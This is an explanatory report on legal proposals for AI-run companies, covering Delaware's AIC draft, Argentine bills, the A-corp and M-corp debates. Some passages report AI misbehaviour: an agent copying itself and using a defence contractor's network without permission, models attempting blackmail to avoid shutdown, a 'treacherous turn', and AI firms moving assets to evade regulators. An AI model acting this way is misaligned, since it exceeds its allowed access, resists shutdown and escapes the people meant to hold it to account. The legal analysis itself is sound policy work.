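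An AI-run company usually depends on more firms than Ooki did. Andon Market needs a landlord, a bank, a phone line, a supplier of stock and a company that provides the AI model. Any of these might also stop serving it without a court order, if the contract allows. The company may survive losing one of them, since an AI agent can look for another, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. A bank account is harder to replace because the next bank will also ask for a human.

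### Software that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a set of programs that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily trace who withdrew what. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the programs' addresses on the Ethereum blockchain.

Firms reacted quickly. GitHub, which hosts software projects, suspended the developers' accounts, and Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses. But the programs kept running. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change or remove the main ones, through a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers.

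Six users sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' "property". The court held that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them. Ownership requires the ability to keep others out, and nobody could stop anyone, including the North Koreans, from using this code. The judges accepted that criminals were exploiting the programs, but said that updating the 1977 law was a job for Congress.

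The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. The next month a Texas judge declared them unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them again.

Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges.

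The *Van Loon* ruling would help few AI-run companies because it interprets one statute and covers only programs that nobody can control. A company's bank account and printing machine are plainly property. Unlike a program on a blockchain, an AI agent usually runs on particular computers that somebody owns and can switch off.

The hardest case would be an AI agent that sold a digital service for cryptocurrency, held the key to its own wallet and used its earnings to rent servers from firms that ignore foreign courts. It would need no bank, landlord or employees. A court could still rule against the agent's company, if it had one, but collecting the money would depend on finding the key, a hosting firm willing to cooperate or the person who started the agent.

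## What would the Delaware and Argentine proposals for AI-run companies allow?

Delaware's draft bill would let an AI agent be the legal manager of a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), during a supervised trial. Each AIC would still need an owner who keeps it funded. Argentina's government wants to go further and allow companies with no human shareholders, though its bill would still require humans to sign for them and be liable for some of their debts. Neither proposal is known to have become law by early December 2026.

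### The origin and status of the Delaware draft

In July 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a joint resolution in favour of a regulatory sandbox for AI. A sandbox exempts selected businesses from some rules for a limited time while officials watch the results. The sandbox would still need a law, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). A subcommittee under Patrick Callahan then began work on a framework for testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to the annual report of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025).

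The result is a 36-page draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). It is dated 2 June 2026 but has no bill number or sponsor. Its main drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a company lawyer in Wilmington, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware.

As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

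### Getting into the trial

A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the secretary of state, would choose the participants. The other members would be the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists appointed by the governor, and two people appointed by the secretary of state. Including the chief justice is awkward, since the Supreme Court would hear appeals in lawsuits against companies the committee admitted. The chief justice could send someone else to the meetings.

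Only an entity organised under Delaware law can apply, which excludes individuals. This is a small obstacle because anyone can form a Delaware LLC for $110. If the T-shirt seller's LLC was formed in Delaware, it could apply, form an AIC and become the AIC's only owner.

The LLC would have to describe what the AI agent will do, how this benefits the public, and what risks it creates for customers and bystanders. It would also have to name a human contact, disclose any convictions, court judgments or investigations involving its key staff, and explain how it would close the business. Finally, it would have to swear that it can shut down the AI agent. This requirement would exclude software that has escaped its creator's control, which was LoPucki's main fear.

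The applicant also lists the Delaware rules it wants to be exempt from. An agency can veto exemptions from the rules it enforces, and criminal and consumer protection laws apply in full. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that the state would learn from the applications which exemptions businesses want.

The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and an unsuccessful applicant cannot appeal to a court.

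Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would open no later than six months after enactment and run for 30 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment. A company would have to register in the sandbox's first six months to get the full 24 months. The draft does not list the end of a test among the events that dissolve an AIC. It is unclear what would happen to an AIC that still owned property or faced a lawsuit when the Act expired.

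The draft also leaves unclear whether an AIC could sell to individuals. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. On a literal reading, the T-shirt seller's AIC could sell shirts to a shop but not to a person. The drafters may not have intended this, because they also require AICs to tell counterparties how to complain about consumer protection matters. If the literal reading is right, the trial would involve few consumers, but it could still endanger bystanders.

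### A company with software as its manager

An AI agent cannot legally manage an ordinary Delaware LLC, because a manager has to be a person. The draft avoids this problem by defining "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager. The AI agent would not count as a person for any other purpose, so it still could not own the printing machine or the company.

The manager would also be the AIC's agent in the legal sense, whereas ordinary law treats software as only a tool of whoever uses it. A supplier would then have a simple argument that an order placed by the AI agent binds the company.

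*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, an episode of the podcast The Innovation Attorney, describes a stricter rule, under which a contract would bind an AIC only if the AI agent's compliance system could prove that the agent acted within its authority. The draft has no such condition, but it does require the manager to document every action in a signed record, which would be useful evidence. Ordinary agency law would govern whatever the draft doesn't cover, and it often protects a supplier who reasonably believed that an agent had authority.

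An AIC must have exactly one member, which cannot be another AIC. If it loses that member, it dissolves, even if its operating agreement says otherwise. An AIC therefore could not be a zero-member company like Bayern's, and two AICs could not own each other. But the draft does not apply these limits to the ownership of the AIC's member. That member could be an ordinary LLC with no human members, if such an LLC can exist. To prevent this, the committee would have to notice it and refuse the application.

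The draft requires an AIC to have an AI agent, whereas the usual requirement is for a human manager. If an AIC loses its AI agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. A court can dissolve an AIC that goes more than 30 days without one.

An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking, but it must file a reasonably detailed statement of that purpose and keep to it. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded the point but did not believe any company would try it.

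Zeberkiewicz also said the AI agents could, for example, file lawsuits, but under section 81-702, only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. If a supplier sent the wrong cotton, the AI agent could complain and negotiate, but the seller's LLC would have to decide whether to sue.

The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but as long as only the member can sue for the AIC, it would have to sue itself to enforce them. A court-appointed receiver winding up the AIC might be able to enforce these duties later.

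### What an AI agent is presumed to know

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A buyer who alleges fraud, for example, normally has to prove that the seller knew a statement was false. That test is hard to apply to software, and section 81-103 replaces it with presumptions.

The AI agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. For example, the AIC might tell a shop that its shirts are organic when an email from the cotton supplier, stored in the AI agent's files, shows that they are not. The shop would not have to prove that the AI agent had taken the email into account.

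The reference to training makes this presumption very broad. Developers train large AI models on much of the public internet, so a claimant could argue that an AIC knew of any published patent or safety warning that its model could reproduce. The draft does not explain how an AIC could rebut the presumption.

The law would also presume that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible human would have foreseen, so an AIC could not easily defend itself by arguing that software has no intentions. These presumptions would apply to the AI agent and the company but not to the member. They would therefore help a claimant win against the AIC without making it easier to reach the member's money.

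### What outsiders and officials could find out

An AIC would be easier to recognise than an ordinary Delaware LLC. Its name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for, and its public certificate would have to name its member and state that an AI agent manages it.

The rules for registered agents are also stricter. An AIC's registered agent must represent more than 50 other entities, keep a real office in Delaware and have a human officer or manager there during business hours. It cannot work solely through a virtual office or a mail-forwarding service. It must forward lawsuits to both the AIC and a human representative chosen by the member. It must follow any state rules on verifying the identity of its contacts, and a court can ban it from working as a registered agent if it breaks them.

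Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must give it the member's name and contact details and explain that the member has a liability shield. It must also disclose that the test is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test will end, and where to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear disputes about the transaction, which could make it pointless for a small shop in Oregon to sue over a few hundred dollars.

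The secretary of state or a deputy could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. They could do this if they had reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the law or was about to, or if it acted outside its stated purpose. The participant could appeal to the committee, which the secretary of state chairs, but not to a court.

The public would see little of this supervision. Quinn points out that the draft exempts many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers whatever applicants and participants submit, including the required description of risks to the public. A cyclist living on the AIC's delivery route, for example, could not ask to see what the company had told the state about the dangers. Officials may share the records with other agencies, and the committee must publish a final report.

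The member's name may not reveal much either. The T-shirt seller's LLC would appear on the AIC's certificate, but Delaware's register does not list the LLC's owners, and American companies no longer report their owners to the federal government. The committee would know at least the human contact, but committee members must keep the records confidential.

### The liability shield

An LLC's owner is normally not liable for its debts, and section 81-303 gives an AIC's member the same basic protection. A claimant might still try to hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent. Under section 81-303, both arguments fail if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act that caused the harm.

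To qualify, the AIC has to pass five tests. Two depend on a minimum capital amount, which the secretary of state would set. The draft gives no figure, so this example uses $100,000. It also supposes that the T-shirt seller's AIC has $400,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash, and owes $250,000.

| Test of adequate capital | The T-shirt AIC |
|---|---|
| It can continue as a going concern | Passes, if the business is sound |
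| It has enough capital for its kind of business | Open to argument |
| It can pay its debts as they fall due | Passes, if it has been paying on time |
| Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible ones, plus the minimum | Passes: $400,000 is more than $350,000 |
| Its cash and similar assets at least equal the minimum | Passes: $120,000 is more than $100,000 |

The tests also limit what the owner can take out. This AIC could pay its member at most $20,000 in cash, because a larger payment would leave it below the minimum.

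### A $5 million injury

Now suppose the AIC's delivery van seriously injures a cyclist, a court orders the AIC to pay $5 million, and no insurance covers the award. The draft does not require an AIC to have insurance, although other laws, such as those on vehicles, may require it.

The AIC now owes $5.25 million and has $400,000, or about 7.6 cents for every dollar of debt. If all its creditors rank equally, the cyclist gets about $381,000 and the others share about $19,000. If the other creditors have priority, they get their $250,000 first and the cyclist gets $150,000. The cyclist is left at least $4.6 million short unless the member has to pay.

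The AIC must usually reimburse its member for the cost of being sued as a member. If the cyclist sues the T-shirt seller's LLC and loses, the LLC's legal bills become another claim on the same $400,000, which could leave even less to share.

The member's position is uncertain. The AIC had enough capital just before the accident, so the added defence should work. But section 81-402 also requires the member to contribute more capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 allows creditors to enforce this duty. After the accident, the AIC would need assets of more than $5.35 million to pass the fourth test. On a literal reading, the member would have to put in just over $4.95 million, and the AIC could then pay the cyclist in full.

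The member would argue that this makes the liability shield worthless, since it would disappear whenever a claim was large enough to matter. It could also cite section 81-303, which protects members from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The cyclist would reply that section 81-303 covers only debts the member would owe "solely" because it is the member, while the duty to add capital is a separate obligation with no exception for large claims. A court could reasonably accept either argument, so legislators should decide which is right before they vote.

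According to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*, Ann Lipton has questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The conflict between these sections is a good reason to share that doubt.

The member also loses the shield if it used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law". The draft defines "willful" broadly, to include violators who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. If the AI agent started renting out electric scooters and the T-shirt seller ignored the invoices, her LLC could be liable for a scooter accident.

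| Situation | What the member owes | What the cyclist can collect |
|---|---|---|
| The shield holds, with no duty to add capital after the accident | Nothing more, but its stake in the AIC is lost | $150,000 to $381,000 |
| The shield holds, but creditors can enforce the duty to add capital | Just over $4.95 million, paid to the AIC | $5 million, if the member has the money |
| The AIC had too little capital before the accident | $5 million if the cyclist proves that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent; it may also have to add capital | Up to $5 million, depending on what the AIC and the member have |
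| Fraud, wilful violation of law or business outside the stated purpose | $5 million, if this caused the injury | The same |

The third situation may be more common than it appears from the numbers. An AIC with only $90,000 in cash on the day of the accident would fail the last test. The cyclist could also argue that $400,000 was never enough capital for a business that sends vans through city traffic. This argument would be stronger after a serious accident than before it, so an owner could not be sure in advance that they had met the standard.

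The cyclist might also sue the member for its own negligence, for instance in choosing software that had already caused accidents. The draft does not affect such claims.

The cyclist may still not collect $5 million after winning against the member. An applicant has to show that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but it may later owe far more than it has. If the member is an LLC with $200,000, its owners also have limited liability, and the cyclist would have to pierce a second corporate veil to collect from them.

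### The arguments over the Delaware draft

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) is the fullest public defence of the bill. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would have most of the power under the bill. Both therefore have an interest in it.

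They argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail because the technology already exists and the laws of several states do not clearly prevent such companies. They say a legal form would create a record of what the AI agent did and, as Nay argued with Gervais in 2023, give the law a definite entity to target. If the United States offers no supervised form, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that courts cannot reach.

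Callahan adds that AI agents are already making transactions and that no one is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. That overstates the problem, because American law already makes a company responsible for the orders its AI agent places.

The prediction about businesses moving offshore is also doubtful, because they have an easier alternative at home. The T-shirt seller could set up an ordinary LLC without contributing any capital and let an AI agent make every decision. She would pay Delaware $300 a year instead of an AIC's $1,000, and would not have to warn her customers or stop after two years. Someone who wanted to avoid responsibility would probably choose the LLC. The AIC would appeal more to businesses that want an exemption from a particular rule, or certainty that an AI agent can lawfully be the manager.

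A voluntary trial could still be useful, because it would produce signed records of what AI agents did as managers, and participants have to report failures. But it would provide little evidence of how careless or dishonest owners behave, since every participant would have volunteered and passed a committee's review.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and lacked a well-developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Zeberkiewicz compares the shield to the protection any LLC has.

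Zeberkiewicz has a point, since an ordinary LLC's owner gets limited liability without meeting any capital test. But a human manager who negligently injures someone can be sued personally, even if the company is also liable. An AI manager has no money, so an injured person has one fewer possible defendant. Whether the minimum capital makes up for this depends on the figure the secretary of state chooses.

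Jenkins, who edits a blog for company lawyers, objects to the draft's whole purpose and asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. To address this danger, the draft requires that the sponsor be able to shut the AI agent down, but it does not require an independent test of that ability before the company starts trading.

Money is another motive for the bill. Taxes and fees from companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit" to the state's income. The trial itself would raise little, since even 1,000 AICs would pay only $1 million in annual tax. The benefit would come from making the AIC permanent, which she says is the aim if the tests go well. The officials who judge the trial would therefore work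 for a state that gains financially if it succeeds.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation into the draft's potential for harm and lack of transparency, according to a committee news release carried by Targeted News Service. TechSpot reports that he wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

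Comer has little time left to pursue this as chairman. Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) names Robert Garcia as the committee's next chair. Garcia could continue the investigation or drop it.

Counterparties receive warnings and an AIC has a distinctive name, which the bill's supporters can cite as transparency. But these measures don't help bystanders, and they don't justify keeping the risk descriptions from the public. Delaware could protect trade secrets and still publish the rest of each application.

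### Argentina's government bill

President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to Argentina's Congress on 29 May 2026, four days before the date on Delaware's draft. The bill would replace the country's general companies law, in force since 1972, so AI-run companies are only one part of it. The government presents AI-run companies as a way to attract technology businesses, along with low corporate tax and a promise not to regulate AI itself.

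The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes the new category as a non-human corporation. AI agents or robots would run it, it could own assets and sign contracts, and it would not need human shareholders. Delaware's draft, by contrast, would require every AIC to have an owner.

The most autonomous version resembles a DAO. Articles 258 to 265 of the bill cover DAOs, including their liability, digital records, supervision and dissolution. This version would still need several humans, according to legal analyses cited by The Next Web. A human legal representative would have to carry out any act that needs a person's signature. A human promoter, who sets the company up, would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Where anti-money-laundering rules apply, the company would also need a human compliance officer.

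In companies that have directors, a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what it does.

Under these requirements, the company would owe the injured cyclist the $5 million, but it is still unclear who would pay. The Next Web describes the promoter's unlimited liability as covering obligations at formation, so it might not cover an accident two years later. Signing documents does not make a legal representative responsible for how a van is driven. If the company had no shareholders and no director had configured the software, the cyclist might be able to claim only against the company's assets.

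The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the bill's best-known critic, argues that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, one of the first companies with tradable shares. Harari replied that this company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire from the city it called Batavia. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia".

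Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI agents should have no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei told his critics that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would deal with a named entity instead of software operating out of their sight.

Harari's criticism applies better to the government's slogans than to the bill, which does require humans to sign papers, set the company up or check for money laundering. But none of them has to make or even review its business decisions. Milei is right that a registered company is easier to sue than an anonymous program, but an existing Argentine company that used the same software would be just as easy to sue and would also have human shareholders and directors.

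Suleyman's comparison is less useful here because the bill would give legal standing to the company. That standing would not extend to an AI system the company owns.

Other critics worry about hidden ownership. On 3 August, the environmental organisation FARN published *EL SENADO DE REMATE* (2026), a joint statement by Argentine civil-society groups. It argues that the company-law reform obscures who really owns a company. The statement deals mainly with land and natural resources, where a hidden owner might be a foreign buyer, and treats the reform as part of a wider package that benefits such buyers.

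In July it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill, and the August statement also treated it as a proposal. By early December, there appear to have been no reports that it had passed.

### The rival Argentine bill

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, has proposed an alternative that would also allow AI-run companies but make a human responsible for each one. The Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* accepts the government's aim of modernising company law, but Pagano objects to diluting responsibility in the process. In her slogan, she promises companies within 24 hours but no "phantom companies".

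Her bill defines an automated company as one whose ordinary operations run wholly or partly on algorithms or AI, without human employees to do its daily tasks. Such a company would have full legal personality and limited liability. A shop like Andon Market, which is managed by an AI agent, might not meet the definition because human clerks serve its customers.

Article 21 requires every automated company to have a human compliance officer who lives in Argentina. This person is responsible for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's obligations to workers, consumers and the tax authorities. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, limited liability is suspended for debts that arose during the vacancy, and the company's administrators and any shareholders who accepted the vacancy must pay those debts themselves. Filling the post restores limited liability only for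 later debts.

This gives owners a strong reason to keep someone in the post, but the bill does not require the officer to have assets or the power to overrule the software. An owner could pay a student with no money to take the job, and the injured cyclist could then sue the student but would collect nothing. A careful professional might refuse a post that carries so much responsibility for decisions made by software.

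Pagano's bill deals with the shortage of money differently, by requiring automated companies above a certain size or level of risk to insure against harm to others. Later regulations would set the thresholds. Insurance could pay the cyclist far more than a company's minimum capital if the cover was large enough. All automated companies would also have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important automated decisions.

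A company could voluntarily register its most important AI systems. If it kept the entry up to date, the law would presume that its compliance officer had been diligent, though a claimant could prove otherwise. This might encourage registration, but it would also make some claims against the officer harder to win.

DAOs would have to name a human contact in Argentina and identify their beneficial owners, or lose limited liability. If a DAO operated anonymously, anyone who in practice governed it or benefited from it would have unlimited liability. The bill sets the threshold for a beneficial owner at 10% of a company's capital or votes, compared with 25% in the former American rule. Courts could also disregard a company's separate legal personality if someone had abused AI to harm others or evade the law.

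The bill requires the digital wallets and keys needed to liquidate a bankrupt company to be traceable and available. This requirement addresses a problem the Ooki case raised, though an order to hand over a key would still fail if only the software had it.

The two countries' proposals differ most in whether somebody must own the company and in who stands behind its debts.

| | Delaware draft | Argentine government bill | Rival Argentine bill |
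|---|---|---|---|
| Who can own the company? | One Delaware entity, never another AIC | Human shareholders optional | Beneficial owners must be identified |
| Who makes the decisions? | An AI agent, by law | AI agents or robots | Humans or AI, with no human staff for daily tasks |
| Which humans are required? | A contact for the committee and a representative of the member | In the DAO version, a legal representative and a promoter; a compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply | A compliance officer living in Argentina; for DAOs, a contact person |
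| Who pays for harm? | The company; the member in some cases, possibly through a duty to add capital | The company; the promoter for obligations at formation; directors who configure or supervise the AI | The company and its insurer; the compliance officer for lawful operation; owners in cases of abuse or a long vacancy |
| Is there a financial safeguard? | Minimum capital, at a level not yet set | Unlimited liability of the promoter | Compulsory insurance for larger or riskier companies |
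| How long would it last? | Tests of up to 24 months; the Act expires after 36 | Permanent | Permanent |
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft, not introduced by 19 November; expected in 2027 | Sent to Congress on 29 May; no known passage | Proposed by one deputy; no known passage |

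## Would companies of their own make AI agents easier or harder to hold to account?

A company gives an injured person something to sue and some money to collect. But it also limits how much that person can collect, and if an AI agent runs it, there may be no human to punish. Some scholars want the law to place AI agents inside companies with identifiable human owners, because fines might then influence what the agents do. Others want to forbid companies that have no identifiable human in control who can stop them.

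### Working out which AI did it

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

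An investigator would first need to connect that decision to a human. Arbel and colleagues call this the "thin" problem of identity and compare it to a bank's duty to know its customers. The human may be blameless, but a court can't consider negligence until it knows who sent the agent. Users and developers have a reason to leave few traces, since a traceable agent exposes them to lawsuits even if they meant no harm.

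Identifying an AI agent's human owner may not be enough, because the owner could be dead, abroad or broke, or could have taken every reasonable precaution. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law may hold Walmart liable if it hired him carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who knew his own plans and could simply have chosen not to carry them out. They want courts to be able to penalize AI agents directly too, for instance by taking the agents' money or withdrawing their permissions.

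To deter AI agents with penalties, courts would have to solve what the article calls the "thick" problem of dividing a changing set of copies, models and helpers into units that each have stable goals. Otherwise a penalty might fall on the wrong unit and deter nobody. Courts couldn't identify these units by model name alone, because two copies of one model may work against each other while two different models cooperate.

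All this assumes that AI agents have goals that differ from their owners' instructions. Developers train models with rewards, and a model may learn something other than what they intended. The article compares this to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but still does so in the bedroom. It also cites experiments in which trading software developed schemes to inflate share prices without being told to, and others in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. For the argument to hold, penalties must be able to change the software's behaviour, but the software doesn't have to be conscious.

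### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new entity, the Algorithmic Corporation (A-corp), which humans would own and AI agents would run. It would have the usual legal powers of a company. Its owners would have to be identifiable, and they could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. The owner would give it to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other AI agents. In the T-shirt business, for example, the manager might let one agent spend $2,000 a week on cotton and let another answer customers but spend nothing. If the second agent ordered a printing machine, the supplier's software would find no valid permission. The company would owe nothing, because an act without the certificate would not legally be the company's.

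Certificates should work well for contracts, because a supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has none. They help less when an AI agent harms a stranger. A cyclist hit by a delivery van has no chance to check for a certificate first, and an agent that breaks into a network has a strong reason not to identify itself.

A voluntary scheme would probably attract only honest businesses. Arbel and colleagues conclude that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they want legal mandates as well as a registry. Governments could enforce the mandates at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power. For example, a data centre might have to refuse any AI agent that had no registered company behind it. Arbel and colleagues also offer this kind of enforcement as an answer to LoPucki's fear that algorithmic companies would settle wherever the rules were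 weakest. It would do less to stop someone who ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

The registry would also have to establish who really owned each company. The article cites the Corporate Transparency Act as a precedent for requiring identifiable owners, but American companies have been exempt from reporting under it since March 2025. A certificate can prove that a message came from a particular A-corp, but it can't rule out that the registered owner is a nominee.

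### Why an AI agent might protect its company's money

The most original part of the proposal is its explanation of how a fine could affect software. An AI agent needs resources such as money and energy to pursue any goal, and it needs computing power to run at all. If it can hold these only through an A-corp, a fine that takes the company's money also sets back the agent's goal. AI safety researchers usually treat the tendency of AI systems to acquire resources as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues argue that it also gives courts some leverage.

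They think the same pressure would solve the thick problem. If an AI manager gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals, that agent might spend the company's money on its own projects. Managers would so have good reason to test their agents, limit their spending and check their work. Companies that didn't do this would tend to lose money, run out of computing power and close. Those that survived would act as if they had a single set of goals, however many AI agents they contained. A court could then fine the company without deciding how many agents were inside it.

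This theory is plausible, but it describes what should happen eventually. No court has yet fined an AI-run company, so it is unknown how the software would respond. Andon Market is not an encouraging example, since Luna lost track of its own rules and the shop was losing money. In the theory, careless companies disappear, but a sponsor with other reasons for running one can keep it open. Even without a sponsor, a failing company can injure people before it closes.

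Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their scheme treats software as if it were human. In reply, they make the good point that the law already uses fines to influence ordinary companies, which don't have minds either.

An AI system might also make a "treacherous turn", cooperating while it is weak and stopping once it no longer needs to. The argument that an agent will comply to protect its resources is weaker here, because it holds only while a court can take away something the agent needs. An agent with money and computing power that the court cannot seize would have little to fear from a fine.

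Another worry is that AI-run companies could gradually take over so much of the economy that humans lose their influence. Human ownership would help, since the profits would still belong to people, but owners who only collected dividends would have little more influence than anyone else.

### The case against companies with no responsible human

*The Rights Monster*, by Hoel and Aguirre (2026), opposes both legal personhood for AI and companies that AI systems run alone. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They call a company run by AI with no responsible human a machine corporation, or M-corp.

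Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes the main scenario of Hoel and Aguirre, who call M-corps "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". In it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group files several court challenges at once, moves whatever it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold the assets. The worst penalty any of them faces is a fine or dissolution, because there is nobody to imprison.

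The scenario is a warning, and parts of it would be difficult to carry out today. DAO companies in the Marshall Islands normally need at least one identified human, and a bank in the United States would ask for one too. Courts can also reverse many transfers that a company makes to cheat its creditors, but each reversal takes a lawsuit, and software could move the money again before the suit was filed.

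Intent could also be hard to prove. To convict a company of a serious crime, prosecutors often have to show what its employees intended. In an M-corp, according to Markovic, the evidence of intent would be in the AI's reasoning logs, which might run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that humans find hard to read.

Hoel and Aguirre are right about unreadable reasoning, but their objection about the number of documents is weaker. Investigators can use AI to search them, and human managers rarely write down their reasons for breaking the law. An AI-run company might be easier to prosecute than a human-run one if its logs were complete, readable and accurate, though a company planning a crime would prefer not to keep such logs.

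One set of proposals would require every company formed or operating in a country to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for its actions. The proposals would also create a national registry of AI agents, with identifiers like licence plates that link each agent to a human supervisor, and ban AI reasoning that humans cannot read. Developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm. New standards from the Financial Action Task Force could keep M-corps out of the banking system.

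Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. They also have no solution to the problem of people who accept money to act as the responsible human.

In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run*, Byrnes predicts that people would easily get round a rule requiring human control, because a human "frontman" could sign the paperwork while AI systems made all the decisions. Byrnes also doubts that owners' preference for staying in charge would prevent this, because even if most people wanted to run one good business themselves, a single person could decide to start 100,000.

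A registry can confirm that the responsible human exists much more easily than it can confirm that he has any control. An inspector could check whether he has the passwords, can stop a payment and knows what the company sold last month, but would have to do this repeatedly for every company. More likely, a court would examine his role only after something had gone wrong.

### Does crime pay for a company with $300,000?

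Much of this dispute concerns deterrence, and an example shows how the company's assets matter. Suppose the T-shirt company can make $2 million by printing a famous brand's logo without permission, with a 20% chance that the authorities will catch it and fine it $5 million.

If the company can pay the whole fine, it loses $5 million one time in five, or $1 million on average. Since the scheme brings in $2 million, breaking the law still makes an average profit of $1 million. To remove that profit, either the fine would have to rise to $10 million or the chance of detection to 40%.

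Now suppose the company pays out the $2 million before the authorities arrive and has only $300,000 left. It can't lose more than $300,000, so the average penalty falls to $60,000 and the average profit rises to $1.94 million. A $50 million fine would not change these figures. Even if the authorities caught the company every time, the scheme would still make $1.7 million. If the $2 million had stayed in the company, the authorities could have taken $2.3 million, and the average profit would have been $1.54 million.

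If the owner has to pay whatever the company can't, the average penalty returns to $1 million. The scheme is still profitable, but raising the fine now raises the average penalty. A $12 million fine would cost $2.4 million on average, more than the scheme brings in. This works only if the owner has the money, which another nearly empty company would not.

Unlike a fine, prison doesn't depend on anybody's assets. Suppose a human manager would keep the whole $2 million and would go to prison if the authorities caught the company. If the company holds only $300,000 and he owes none of the fine himself, prison will deter him only if he would give up more than $9.7 million to avoid it. A salaried manager is much easier to deter. If the scheme would earn her a $50,000 bonus, she should refuse as long as avoiding prison is worth more than $250,000 to her, as it would be to most people.

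| Who could be penalised | Average penalty | Average result of breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| A company that can pay the full $5 million | $1 million | Profit of $1 million |
| A company with $300,000 left | $60,000 | Profit of $1.94 million |
| A company with $300,000 left, and an owner who pays the rest of the $5 million | $1 million | Profit of $1 million |
| A company with $300,000 left, and an owner who pays the rest of a $12 million fine | $2.4 million | Loss of $400,000 |
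| A company with $300,000 left, and a manager who keeps the proceeds and risks prison | $60,000 and a 20% chance of prison | Not worth it if avoiding prison is worth over $9.7 million to the manager |
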